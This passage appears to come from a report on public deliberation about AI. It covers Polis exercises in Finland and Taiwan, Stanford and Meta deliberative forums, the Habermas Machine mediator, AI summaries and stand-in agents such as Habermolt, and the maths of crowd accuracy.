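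In Finland, participants proposed more than 560 statements and moderators accepted 171. Moderators rejected duplicates and vague statements. To keep the focus on public services, they also rejected many statements about AI's effects on society and democracy. Sitra's *What do you think about AI, Finland?* had announced that if one narrow theme took over, moderators would choose statements from other areas. That is a sensible way to get breadth, but it kept participants from moving the discussion to the subject many of them wanted to talk about.

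The priority formula gives early voters a large influence over which statements other people see. If two statements are equally divisive, one with ten agreements and no other votes is 121 times as likely to come up next as one with ten disagreements. Passes lower a statement's priority even more: five agreements give it 1,296 times the weight that five passes do. If the first five people to see the clinic statement live in a city and pass because they have no opinion, hardly anyone else may see it. Gelauff notes that Polis showed statements with equal probability until January 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug.

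### What happened after the votes

Nearly 2,000 people took part in vTaiwan's conversation about Uber, and about 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. Moderation and the seven-vote rule left 98 statements and 1,238 people. Besides insurance, both groups supported fair regulation and better taxi services. Wording affected whether the groups agreed. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but accepted that taxi services could improve.

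In the vTaiwan process, face-to-face talks took place after the online stage and before any law. Sitra's *What do you think, Finland?* (2023) credits Polis with determining the conditions under which Uber could operate in Taiwan. That may overstate Polis's role, since the later talks could have produced some of the same conditions without it.

Sitra ran its first Polis exercise from 15 September to 13 October 2023, and about 18,000 people voted on the direction Finland should take. Sitra planned to send the results to political parties, ministries and the media by the end of the year, according to its *What is the “What do you think, Finland?” experiment all about?* (2023). The plan didn't commit decision-makers to act on the results.

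The 2025 discussion had a more definite result: Sitra and Reaktor, a technology consultancy, turned the votes into a rulebook for AI in public services. According to Sitra's *Finns expect the use of AI in public services to be transparent*, the rulebook can guide the training of language models in the future. The preface to *Demokraattinen tekoäly Suomessa* (Härkönen, Hantula and Aalto, 2026), the memo that presents the rules, cautions that the findings do not in themselves steer decisions. Taiwan had about a ninth as many participants as Finland did in 2023, but their votes fed into a process designed to end in regulation.

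## Does discussion change what a crowd contributes?

Polis participants can't reply to one another's statements, so someone who rejects a statement never hears why its author wrote it. In a discussion about the clinic example, a city resident who wants a cautious chatbot could hear a remote resident's reasons for wanting direct answers. She might also have to say how many wrong answers she would accept in return for more helpful ones, which polls rarely ask people. She may still want caution afterwards, but she will know its drawbacks.

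James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, introduced deliberative polling in the 1990s to estimate what the public would think about an issue if people could consider it under good conditions. The result is hypothetical, because it describes a better-informed public than the one that will use the chatbot.

### Three goals that are hard to combine

Fishkin argues that political equality, mass participation and deliberation tend to come at one another's expense. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give an example of each pairing:

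- **Equality and participation, without deliberation:** in a large-scale vote everyone counts the same, but voters need not have thought about the question.
- **Participation and deliberation, without equality:** anyone can argue in an open online forum, but organised interests can dominate it.
- **Equality and deliberation, without mass participation:** a deliberative poll gives a few hundred people an equal chance to speak and leaves out everyone else.

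Group size is a large part of what makes discussion difficult in a crowd. If 1,000 people shared an hour equally, each would get 3.6 seconds to speak. Splitting them into rooms of twelve would give each person five minutes, but nobody would hear more than eleven others.

### From the first survey to the second

A deliberative poll goes through these steps:

1. Organisers recruit a sample and survey its opinions. They set some people aside as a control group, who answer both surveys but don't take part in the event.
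2. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks these for balance.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in groups of about 8 to 15.
4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in front of everyone. Group discussions and expert sessions usually alternate.
5. Everyone answers the survey again. Nobody has to reach a consensus.

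A citizens' assembly usually takes longer, and its members have to agree on recommendations. Snohomish County in Washington State held one on how the county government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and spent more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 each. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

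A deliberative poll measures how many people still disagree at the end, but participants can only rate proposals that the organisers wrote. Assembly members can shape the recommendations, but a list of approved recommendations leaves out what a minority wanted.

### Software as the moderator

Stanford's AI forums use a video platform that works without human moderators, who are expensive. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, October 2026 preprint), written by the platform's developers, explains how it runs a discussion. Microphones stay muted until someone clicks a button to speak. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds by default, and others wait in a queue that the whole room can see. Anyone who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt, which sometimes includes the argument the group has discussed least. Participants vote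 on when to move to the next topic, though the software moves them on if they run 20% over time. AI tools flag possible abuse, but a human supervisor decides whether to step in.

Discussion on the platform without a human moderator seems to change opinions about as much as discussion with one. Gelauff and colleagues report a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, on video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. Neither trial's report had completed peer review.

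Light moderation may also make people more willing to accept the process. In the Singapore experiment, Perrault and Zhang found that participants under heavier moderation thought the policy less legitimate and other people's claims less valid. The experiment used a written forum, so the result may not carry over to video.

### What participants concluded about AI

The main exercises on AI have been these:

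| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Chatbots (Meta) | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 |
| Oct 2024 | AI agents (Meta) | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 911 |
| Autumn 2025 | Colorado's AI law | US | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado |
| Nov 2025 | AI agents (six companies) | India, US | 503 |
| Nov 2025 | AI glasses (Meta) | India, US | 319 in the US |

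The 2024 figure counts everyone who was assigned to a discussion room, so it is probably higher than the number who finished.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in the 2023 forum became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. In the United States, support fell from 44% to 34%. Support rose in all four countries for letting chatbots use past conversations if users know about it and can delete them.

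The industry-wide forum of 2025 dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft collaborated on it. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to the riskier uses if the user had to give final approval. They also wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture by asking rather than guessing from language or location.

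The forum on AI glasses took place in the same month, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published its American results in June. The table gives percentages before and after discussion.

| The glasses should … | Oppose | In the middle | Support | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decide for themselves what to capture | 55 → 73 | 14 → 7 | 18 → 16 | 13 → 4 |
| decide, but ask the wearer first | 29 → 33 | 14 → 17 | 41 → 46 | 15 → 4 |
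| capture only when the wearer says so | 9 → 3 | 9 → 9 | 73 → 86 | 10 → 2 |

Much of the change came from people forming an opinion. On the first proposal, opposition rose by 18 points while support fell by only 2. On the second, support and opposition both grew but the average rating barely moved, so a reader who saw only the averages would miss the change.

Participants also learned some facts, mainly vocabulary. The share who could define an AI "hallucination" rose from 38% to 55%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12% to 13%.

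The third exercise, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, asked people about an actual law, Colorado's act on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The state has since repealed and replaced the law.

### Did discussion cause the changes?

People's answers can change between surveys for other reasons, such as news about AI. The 2023 forum used control groups to allow for this. Chang and colleagues compared participants' changes with the control group's on 36 ratings in each of four countries, making 144 comparisons. The difference was significant in 30: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven. The forum therefore probably changed some opinions, but there is no clear evidence that it changed most of the ratings.

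Discussion also had different effects in different countries. One proposal would let people use a chatbot to help with their relationships without telling the other person. Compared with the control groups, Brazilians became less favourable to it and Germans became more favourable.

Differences in who took part weaken these comparisons. Organisers assigned people to the two groups before the event, but only 39% of those invited took part and finished, compared with 74% of the control group. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be readier to change their minds than people who fill in a second survey. Gelauff and colleagues describe a solution by Arnesen and colleagues (2024), who compared two groups that discussed different topics, so that everyone in the comparison had agreed to deliberate.

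The 2025 forum on AI glasses also had a control group, but the Stanford report compares the two groups only as they were before the event. It is therefore impossible to tell from the published figures how much of the change in the table above would have happened without the forum.

### Does discussion widen or narrow the range of views?

The evidence is mixed on whether discussion narrows differences between groups. Chang and colleagues found that gaps generally narrowed after discussion between people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't. In the glasses forum, average ratings differed significantly between urban, suburban and rural participants on ten proposals before discussion and two afterwards. But the number of proposals on which ratings differed by education rose from one to seven. The least educated group made up only about 4% of the sample, so I wouldn't rely much on the education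 result.

Discussion can narrow the range of views for good or bad reasons. If rural participants drop an objection because someone has answered it, the process has worked. But if they drop it because they are outnumbered, the process has removed a value that a poll would have recorded. Two sets of survey answers can't distinguish these cases.

One known danger of discussion is group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way can move to a more extreme version of the same view. The results on AI glasses fit this pattern, since most participants already wanted the wearer in control and even more did afterwards. Better arguments for control could also explain that shift. The 2023 results on past conversations don't fit the pattern. Americans at first favoured letting chatbots use past conversations without notice, by 44% to 36%, but ended up opposed by 52% to 34%. The control group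 moved in the same direction, but less than half as far.

Mixed groups are the usual safeguard, and Stanford's platform assigns people to rooms largely at random. A group's makeup also affects how its members judge the process. Perrault and Zhang sorted participants into groups that mostly agreed with government policy, mostly disagreed with it, or were mixed. The groups that mostly agreed rated the procedure as fairer than the other two did, so high satisfaction may partly reflect a group's makeup.

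New considerations are harder to count, because the second survey repeats the questions of the first. In the glasses forum, some participants pointed out that always-on glasses could describe the surroundings to blind people, who would otherwise have to keep granting permission. A developer might not have thought of this specific exception. It appears in the report's account of the discussions, but the survey result is still 73% against, so a company that read only the percentages would miss it.

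### Who speaks and who leaves

Even a well-run discussion gives people little time. An hour-long session with 15 minutes for choosing questions and 5 for instructions leaves twelve people about three minutes each, or four or five 45-second turns. The queue is first come, first served, so people who click more often can speak more. The developers tried a weighted queue that was slightly more equitable, but the simple one did better in early tests because participants could see how it worked. In the glasses forum, over 90% of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part. This shows that people felt able to speak, but not that they spoke equally. Even with equal time, a confident speaker can persuade more people than a nervous one.

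Practitioners disagree somewhat about what helps. Demos tried audio-only rooms in its Camden trial, partly to see whether people would feel more comfortable speaking up. This didn't seem to make much difference, and several participants said they would rather have seen each other. Gelauff and colleagues concede that people who meet online miss the chance to form friendships over coffee, and that some have no quiet room to talk in.

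Many people leave before the end or never start. For the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people. About a third were interested, organisers invited 3,974 of those, and 1,545 finished, or 9% of the people interviewed. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, and say the results generalise to each country's population. This seems too strong, because the weights can't correct for whatever else made the other 91% different. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* also reports large losses. Of 570 people in the treatment and control groups of a national deliberation, 271 completed the second survey.

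Those who did turn up often missed part of the event. Totals in the chapter by Gelauff and colleagues imply that participants in the glasses forum spent an average of 1.7 of the five scheduled hours in discussion rooms. The average includes people who left almost at once, so those who finished presumably spent longer there. It still suggests that many people in these forums gave their opinions after less discussion than was scheduled.

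### Who writes the briefing

Participants get most of their information from the briefing, so whoever writes it has a lot of influence. In all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, more people thought AI had a positive impact after the event than before, with increases of 1 to 12 percentage points. A sceptic could say that Meta had paid for a weekend event that persuaded people to view AI more favourably.

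The organisers can reasonably reply that outsiders vetted the materials for the 2025 industry forum. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, which comes from the university centre that houses Fishkin's lab, names the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions among them. Participants also heard about AI's drawbacks. In 2023 the share of American participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%. However, 20% of participants in the glasses forum thought the platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

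Even a briefing that presents both sides of every proposal fairly can leave out the proposal that participants would have cared about most. The three proposals on what AI glasses may capture, for example, all assumed that people would be wearing them. The automated prompts have the same limit, because they can bring a neglected argument back into the conversation only if the organisers approved it in advance. This is one reason to want an organiser with no stake in the answer. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments.

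### What the companies did with the results

The sponsors have said little about acting on what they heard. Meta's account of the industry-wide forum lists the findings and calls public consultation an important step, but names no product or policy that changed. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards, which suggests the forum confirmed Cohere's priorities without adding to them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* announced a July 2026 symposium meant to lead to guidelines and industry-wide recommendations.

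Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's partnership with Stanford, still thinks companies should do more of this. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), he proposes that the public define values and priorities while experts work out how to implement them. But he admits that many early efforts were "easily siloed away from core governance". He expects public anger about AI to change that, since companies now have a commercial reason to listen.

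## Do AI mediators, summaries and stand-ins keep minority views?

Participants in a deliberative poll spend hours on it and hear from about a dozen other people. A language model could reduce this work by acting as a mediator that drafts a statement a group might accept, by summarising thousands of comments for organisers, or even by standing in for people and giving opinions on their behalf. Each of these adds a step where a view can be lost. Sharoff (2026) warns in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that language models tend to amplify the most frequent patterns in their training data, so one would expect unusual views to disappear first.

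### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Each participant communicates only with the software, in private, much as some human mediators meet each side separately.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of usually five people. A group spent about 15 minutes on each question:

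1. Each person has five minutes to write a short opinion in private.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write 16 candidate group statements.
3. A reward model, which learned from earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the 16, based on what that member wrote.
4. The software holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements for the group to see.
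5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The software uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group ranks those.
7. Everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

Real people vote only on statements that have already won a simulated vote. If the reward model predicts someone's preferences wrongly, a statement they would have liked may never reach them. In their 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this is more likely for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They also say the 2024 system avoided exact duplicates but had no other mechanism to make the candidate statements varied.

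### What the voting rule means for a minority

Both elections use the Schulze method, which counts, for each pair of statements, how many rankings put one above the other. If one statement beats every other, it wins. Sometimes none does, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its weakest victory. A finishes above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A. Near-identical statements don't split the vote under this rule, which is useful when a single model has written all 16 statements.

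Suppose five people discuss the medical chatbot. Three live in a city and two live a day's travel from a clinic.

| Statement | Three city residents | Two remote residents |
|---|---|---|
| A: always send users to a doctor | 1st | 3rd |
| B: send users to a doctor if they can reach one, otherwise answer | 2nd | 2nd |
| C: always answer directly | 3rd | 1st |

A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it wins. B, the compromise, loses even though nobody ranks it last. Under the Schulze method, any statement that more than half the group puts first will win, however much the others dislike it. B would beat A by three votes to two if one city resident changed their mind, perhaps after reading a revised statement that explains the problem of distance.

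Other rules would treat the minority differently. According to the 2026 paper, researchers tried several on a forerunner of the Habermas Machine. One weighted everyone's satisfaction equally, while another used only the least satisfied person's score and would probably have chosen B. These rules need a score for how much each person likes a statement, and they assume that one person's score means the same as another's. People can also gain influence by exaggerating their scores. Rankings avoid both problems, but the Schulze method gives a minority no special protection, so any protection has to come from how the model writes the statements and from participants' willingness to compromise.

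### Do people prefer its statements?

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Most came from an online crowdsourcing platform, and only 200 were in a sample chosen to represent the population.

The comparison with human mediators involved 439 people in 75 groups. The researchers picked one member of each group at random to be the mediator, trained them, and offered a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's in 56% of comparisons. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly. Those statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but their endorsement was still stronger when the researchers controlled for length.

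This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and it doesn't show that the AI would beat a professional. The 155 outside raters who judged the statements thought the AI captured the majority's perspective better, but they saw no significant difference in whether the minority's view was included. The groups in this comparison didn't write critiques, so the comparison tested only the first half of the procedure.

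Critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with a total of 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply favoured the statement they saw last, after putting more work into it, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the AI was given them for only some of the new statements. Groups ranked the statements written using the critiques higher than those written without them.

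Mediation also brought people's opinions closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of a question and the percentage on the other, grew by about eight percentage points on average. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement didn't change. The effect may not require an AI, since opinions seemed to converge in a similar way when a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's, though this finding was exploratory.

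### Minority views in the text and in people's minds

To see whose position a group statement reflected, the researchers used a model that turns a text into 768 numbers, giving texts with similar meanings similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line between a sentence that rejected the proposal and one that accepted it. They placed everyone's opinions and the group statements on this line, then estimated the mix of majority and minority opinions that would produce each statement's position.

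Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, exactly in proportion, and 0.36 in the revised statements. The researchers' explanation is that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's view. If so, minorities gain most from the critique round, and an organiser who skipped it to save time would lose the most valuable part of the process.

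This method measures only how far a statement leans towards yes or no. In the clinic example, the statement "chatbots should sometimes answer directly" lies between the two sides and could score well without mentioning distance, which was the remote residents' whole point. The line also only approximates people's positions, accounting for about 41% of the variation in how participants rated their own views. The result is good evidence that the minority's yes-or-no position influences the revised statements, but weaker evidence that the statements keep the minority's reasons.

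Participants' own opinions, however, more often moved toward the majority. Of 1,047 discussions, 803 began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, depending on the set of groups, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A developer would therefore see a little more of the minority's position in the revised statement than its numbers justify, but would probably find fewer people holding it if they surveyed participants afterwards. As with ordinary discussion, these figures can't show why people changed sides.

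The representative sample of 200 met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly usually has. Some minority views gained a lot of support. The share who supported making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence that one-sided AI statements had caused the shifts, though the test could have missed a small effect.

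### Is agreement the right aim?

Several political theorists object to the whole approach. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement an AI consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues partly that Habermas never said people should organise deliberation with consensus as its goal. A group can endorse a statement because the wording is vague, and a disagreement the group should have faced then goes unrecorded.

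Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design narrows politics, simplifies deliberation and gives humans a secondary role. The procedure gives some support to this, since people write two paragraphs and do some ranking for each question but never address one another. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo, 2025) goes further, warning that treating technology as a fix distracts from whether mini-publics are desirable at all. It favours mass politics and collective actors over small selected groups.

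The developers also made choices about values that participants don't see. They chose a voting rule that lets a bare majority win, and they trained the system to maximise endorsement. They also chose the topics, by having a language model generate 10,000 questions and keeping about 5,500 after removing, among others, those likely to provoke offensive comments. Their caution is understandable, but some minorities' most important concerns may be on those subjects.

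Tessler and colleagues (2026) address worries similar to those of Volpe and Palomo Hernández, though they don't name either. They argue that finding common ground needn't mean finding consensus. A statement could record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the next discussion an agenda. They add that people might accept a result they dislike because they consider the process fair, and that the AI's statements are only proposals, which people can revise or reject. In response to the worry about hidden choices, they argue that the voting rule is a separate, visible part of the system, so organisers could replace it with one that gives minorities more weight.

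The version that people tested mostly produced statements of shared belief, and its training rewarded approval rather than an accurate record of disagreement, so this defence is fair only as an account of what such a system could do. A visible voting rule helps only if someone outside the development team can question it, and the language model that drafts the candidate statements is much harder to inspect than the rule that chooses between them.

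Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a group has no single will for the right method to find. Different methods give different reasonable pictures of the group's views, so organisers should use the results to help people see where they stand, not to bind them. This sensible limit matters most to minorities, who may have no chance to point out what a group statement omits if it settles the matter instead of starting a debate.

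### People who would rather not deal with an AI

Sharoff describes a study that asked 1,850 people in Germany how useful AI would be for various tasks in deliberation. They were less willing to take part if AI led the process, especially those already sceptical of AI. The study didn't show them any AI-written statements, and some might have changed their minds after seeing a good one. Sharoff's account is also second-hand and may be inexact, since the same chapter wrongly describes all 5,734 participants in the Habermas Machine experiments as a representative sample.

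If the finding holds, it is a serious problem for using AI mediation to decide how AI should behave. People with the strongest doubts about the technology are the most likely to stay away, and weighting can't recover their views. Even if the mediator represented every participant perfectly, its statement could still be too favourable to AI.

To address such distrust, Tessler and colleagues propose explaining clearly how the system works and letting participants see and correct its predictions of their preferences. A human mediator could also use the AI's statements as drafts. These seem like good ideas, but people who refuse to join will never see the corrections screen. Offering a human-led group as well would be simpler, though it would give up some of the savings.

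AI might also bring in people whom ordinary deliberation excludes. Sharoff describes iDem, an EU-funded project that uses language models to simplify official text for older people, migrants and people with intellectual disabilities. The project found that 92% to 96% of the sentences in the European Parliament and United Nations documents it examined needed simplifying. Sharoff suggests that models could also turn a personal story into the kind of formal argument that institutions take seriously. This could give a remote resident more influence. But the rewriting can easily drop important details, so whoever checks the result should ask the storyteller whether anything is missing.

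### Summaries of thousands of comments

The 2024 experiments used small groups, and larger groups make the task harder. The average opinion was 65 words long, so 1,000 of them would total 65,000 words and take roughly four and a half hours to read. A conscientious official could manage that, but one can't expect every participant to. Revel and Pénigaud quote the head of Polis as saying that reporting has always been a bottleneck there, because conversations take a lot of work to moderate and the results are dense. A two-minute summary would save everyone a great deal of time.

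Deciding what to leave out of a summary is difficult. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 comments say that a chatbot's caution should depend on whether the user can reach a doctor. In a ten-sentence summary that gave every view proportionate space, this one would get six-tenths of a sentence. The model could easily omit it or merge it with other requests for less caution, and nobody who reads only the summary would notice. Tessler and colleagues also warn that a system seeking broad approval from a large group may produce short, bland statements, and that with 1,000 opinions it is already hard to check whether the model has invented some of the views in its statement.

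They suggest working in stages, so that many people could take part in the kind of deliberation that Fishkin's polls have to limit to a few hundred. A thousand residents would join 100 virtual tables of ten. The software would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, then across the clusters. Participants could read the statements from every stage and see where their point disappeared.

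This concern might well disappear early. If the 60 people who share it are seated at random, about 46 tables will have at least one of them, but only about 12 will have two or more. They will almost certainly be outnumbered at every table, and their point has to survive three rounds of merging. Organisers could seat them together, but would first have to identify them.

Revel and Pénigaud imagine summaries that list the conflicts people can't resolve alongside the points they share. A list of several statements leaves more room for minority views than one paragraph does. Generative social choice, a line of research that combines language models with voting theory, offers guarantees for such lists.

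Organisers also need some way to check what a summary has lost. Zaghouani proposes a measure called erasure:

erasure = Σₓ *w*(*x*) · [1 − max *s*(*c*, *x*)]

Here *x* stands for each critique that someone has marked as important, *w*(*x*) is its weight, and *s*(*c*, *x*) is its similarity to a clause *c* of the summary. The formula uses the most similar clause. If the critique about distance has a weight of 1 and its closest match has a similarity of 0.9, it adds 0.1 to the erasure score. With a similarity of 0.3, it would add 0.7. The software could then select summaries with low scores, even if they get slightly less approval.

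This would at least make the loss visible, but similarity doesn't reliably show whether two statements mean the same thing. "Advice should depend on distance from a clinic" and "advice should not depend on distance from a clinic" use almost the same words, so software might count the second as a good match for the first. Someone also has to mark the critique as important, and the 60 people may not be there to do it.

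Zaghouani's other idea is closer to the test for whether participation broadens values. Software would remove a contribution, generate the summary again and check whether the clause that the contribution seemed to support had disappeared. If the clause remained, the contribution probably made no difference. Like that test, this check would need many repetitions to be fair. Participants could also challenge clauses that misrepresented them. Zaghouani proposes this system but reports no trial of it.

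### Sending an AI in your place

An AI stand-in saves people much more time, because they don't have to be there at all. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, Habermolt, that uses such stand-ins. An AI agent interviews a user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks for open discussions and joins those that its notes seem to cover. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the candidate group statements and can add one of its own. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winner, and recalculates it as agents join or users make corrections. Once a week, users get an email with one of their agent's actions to review, the one that another model rated most likely to misrepresent them.

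The user might spend a few minutes on an interview, then take part in dozens of discussions without knowing about most of them. By the time of the report, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

The agents' opinions were fairly similar. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each discussion, on a scale where identical texts would score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although almost all the agents had substantial notes about their users.

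Agents with longer notes wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more similar to the rest. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747. A plausible explanation, which Low and colleagues suggest but don't claim to have proved, is that agents fall back on the model's default view of a topic when their notes contain little about it. If so, dozens of people would appear to have taken part in a discussion that mostly contained the model's view.

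The evidence is limited because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who request an interview may already have stronger or more unusual views. People can also use similar wording for different positions. Still, interviewing people about the actual question appears to preserve more variety than working from general notes, though it takes up some of the time the stand-in was supposed to save.

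Users can correct their agents, but few do. Of 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, though many probably never looked. Correcting the notes changes only the agent's future opinions, not what it has already said in other discussions. The model's default is probably close to conventional views, so people who hold those views lose little from this, but people with unusual views have to keep checking their agents.

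Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten of the site's discussions. Two language models each judged whether a method's statement or a plain AI summary of all the opinions better represented each agent's user. Habermolt's own method won 62% of these comparisons with one judge and 93% with the other. In another method, a model wrote candidate statements that reflected distinctive minority positions, and the agents then ranked them. The resulting statements won only 14% and 23% of comparisons.

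That low score doesn't make it a bad method, because a statement that represents only a few people will always score low on a test that counts how many people prefer it. The judges were also unreliable. For a summary prompted to be specific, one gave a win rate of 26% and the other 87%.

Deciding what counts as a faithful stand-in is also hard. Low and colleagues describe earlier work that requires an agent to produce the same group outcome as the person it represents would have. This standard is too easy to meet when the people represented are in the minority. If 60 of 1,000 people would have lost the vote anyway, their stand-ins could vote with the majority without changing the result, and would meet the standard even though nobody had expressed the 60 people's view.

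### Simulated publics

Habermolt's agents at least represent real users who can correct them. A simulated respondent, by contrast, is a model that answers as an invented or typical member of a group, such as a 70-year-old woman in a rural area, and takes none of the public's time. Revel and Pénigaud mention proposals to simulate whole citizens' assemblies and use the results to align powerful AI systems with human values.

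Simulation can remove disagreement within a group. Suppose that out of 100 remote residents, 60 want direct answers and 40 prefer caution. A model that answers as a typical remote resident 100 times, giving the most probable answer each time, will choose direct answers all 100 times. It could match the real split by varying its answers in the right proportions, but the organisers would have to know those proportions already, and surveys are usually run to find them out. A model's training can also rule out some answers, as probably happened when Westwood's program never endorsed two of the items about social chaos.

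The people being simulated also can't object, since they don't know it is happening. Low and colleagues accept that simulations may help to test a hypothesis or find weaknesses in a proposal, but say simulations can't show how any particular person would respond. A developer could reasonably use one to try out a questionnaire before sending it to real people. The simulated answers might also include a consideration the developer had overlooked, because the training text contains so many people's views. But they won't reflect recent local changes, such as the nearest clinic closing last month.

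## Do swarm and collective intelligence methods represent values or improve accuracy?

Organisers sometimes consult a crowd to improve accuracy rather than to represent people's values, because many people's combined judgements are often more accurate than one person's. Researchers call this collective intelligence. Swarm platforms, on which a group settles on an answer together in real time, are designed to increase it. Their developers are also testing them for civic deliberation, where the aim is usually to find out what people want. However, nearly all the evidence for these platforms is about accuracy, and a method that produces accurate answers may not be good at finding out what people want.

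### Why crowds can be accurate

Suppose three people estimate what percentage of a chatbot's medical answers contain a mistake. They say 10, 20 and 60, and the truth is 25. Their average is 30, which is closer than two of the three got. Using squared errors:

- The crowd's squared error is (30 − 25)² = 25.
- The average individual squared error is (15² + 5² + 35²) / 3 = 491.7.
- The variance of the estimates, which is their average squared distance from their own mean, is (20² + 10² + 30²) / 3 = 466.7.

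And 491.7 − 466.7 = 25. This always works, and the general result is the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

Each person's error is the sum of two parts, their difference from the crowd's average and the average's difference from the truth. In the mean of the squared errors, the terms that multiply the two parts together cancel, because differences from an average always add up to zero.

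Variety helps when people miss in different directions and their mistakes cancel out, but more variety doesn't always mean more accuracy. Estimates of 10, 20 and 30 would also give a crowd error of 25, with a variance of only 66.7, because the individual estimates are more accurate. If the third person had said 600, the variance would be enormous and the average would be 210.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, covers votes between two answers. If each voter judges independently and is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time, less often than a single voter.

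Independence is hard to get in practice. *Tool and Trainer* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, simulated committees from the answers of people who had worked without AI. Individuals were right 67.8% of the time on average, and majority votes raised this to 70.5%. With independent errors it would have been 75.6%, but people tended to get the same cases wrong, so the committees got only about a third of the expected gain.

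### When there is no correct answer

Both theorems compare a crowd's answer with a true value. Suppose we ask the same three people what percentage of wrong answers they would *accept* in return for a chatbot that answers directly. The two city residents say 10 and 20, and the remote resident says 60. The average is still 30, but there is no true value, like the earlier 25, to compare it with. Averaging reduced people's errors in the first exercise, but here it hides their disagreement, and a developer who sees only the 30 won't know that anybody would accept 60.

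Some philosophers think moral questions have correct answers. Condorcet's theorem might then apply, but only if people were right more than half the time, and nobody knows how to check that.

The kind of diversity a crowd has therefore matters. Cognitive diversity means differences in what people know and how they reason, like those between a radiologist and a surgeon who both want the patient to recover. Diversity of values means differences in what people want. Two neighbours who agree on every fact about a chatbot can still disagree about whether it should give direct answers. The two kinds often occur together, since living far from a clinic affects both what you know and what you want. So organisers who recruit for accuracy may also get people with varied values, and then lose that variation by averaging their answers.

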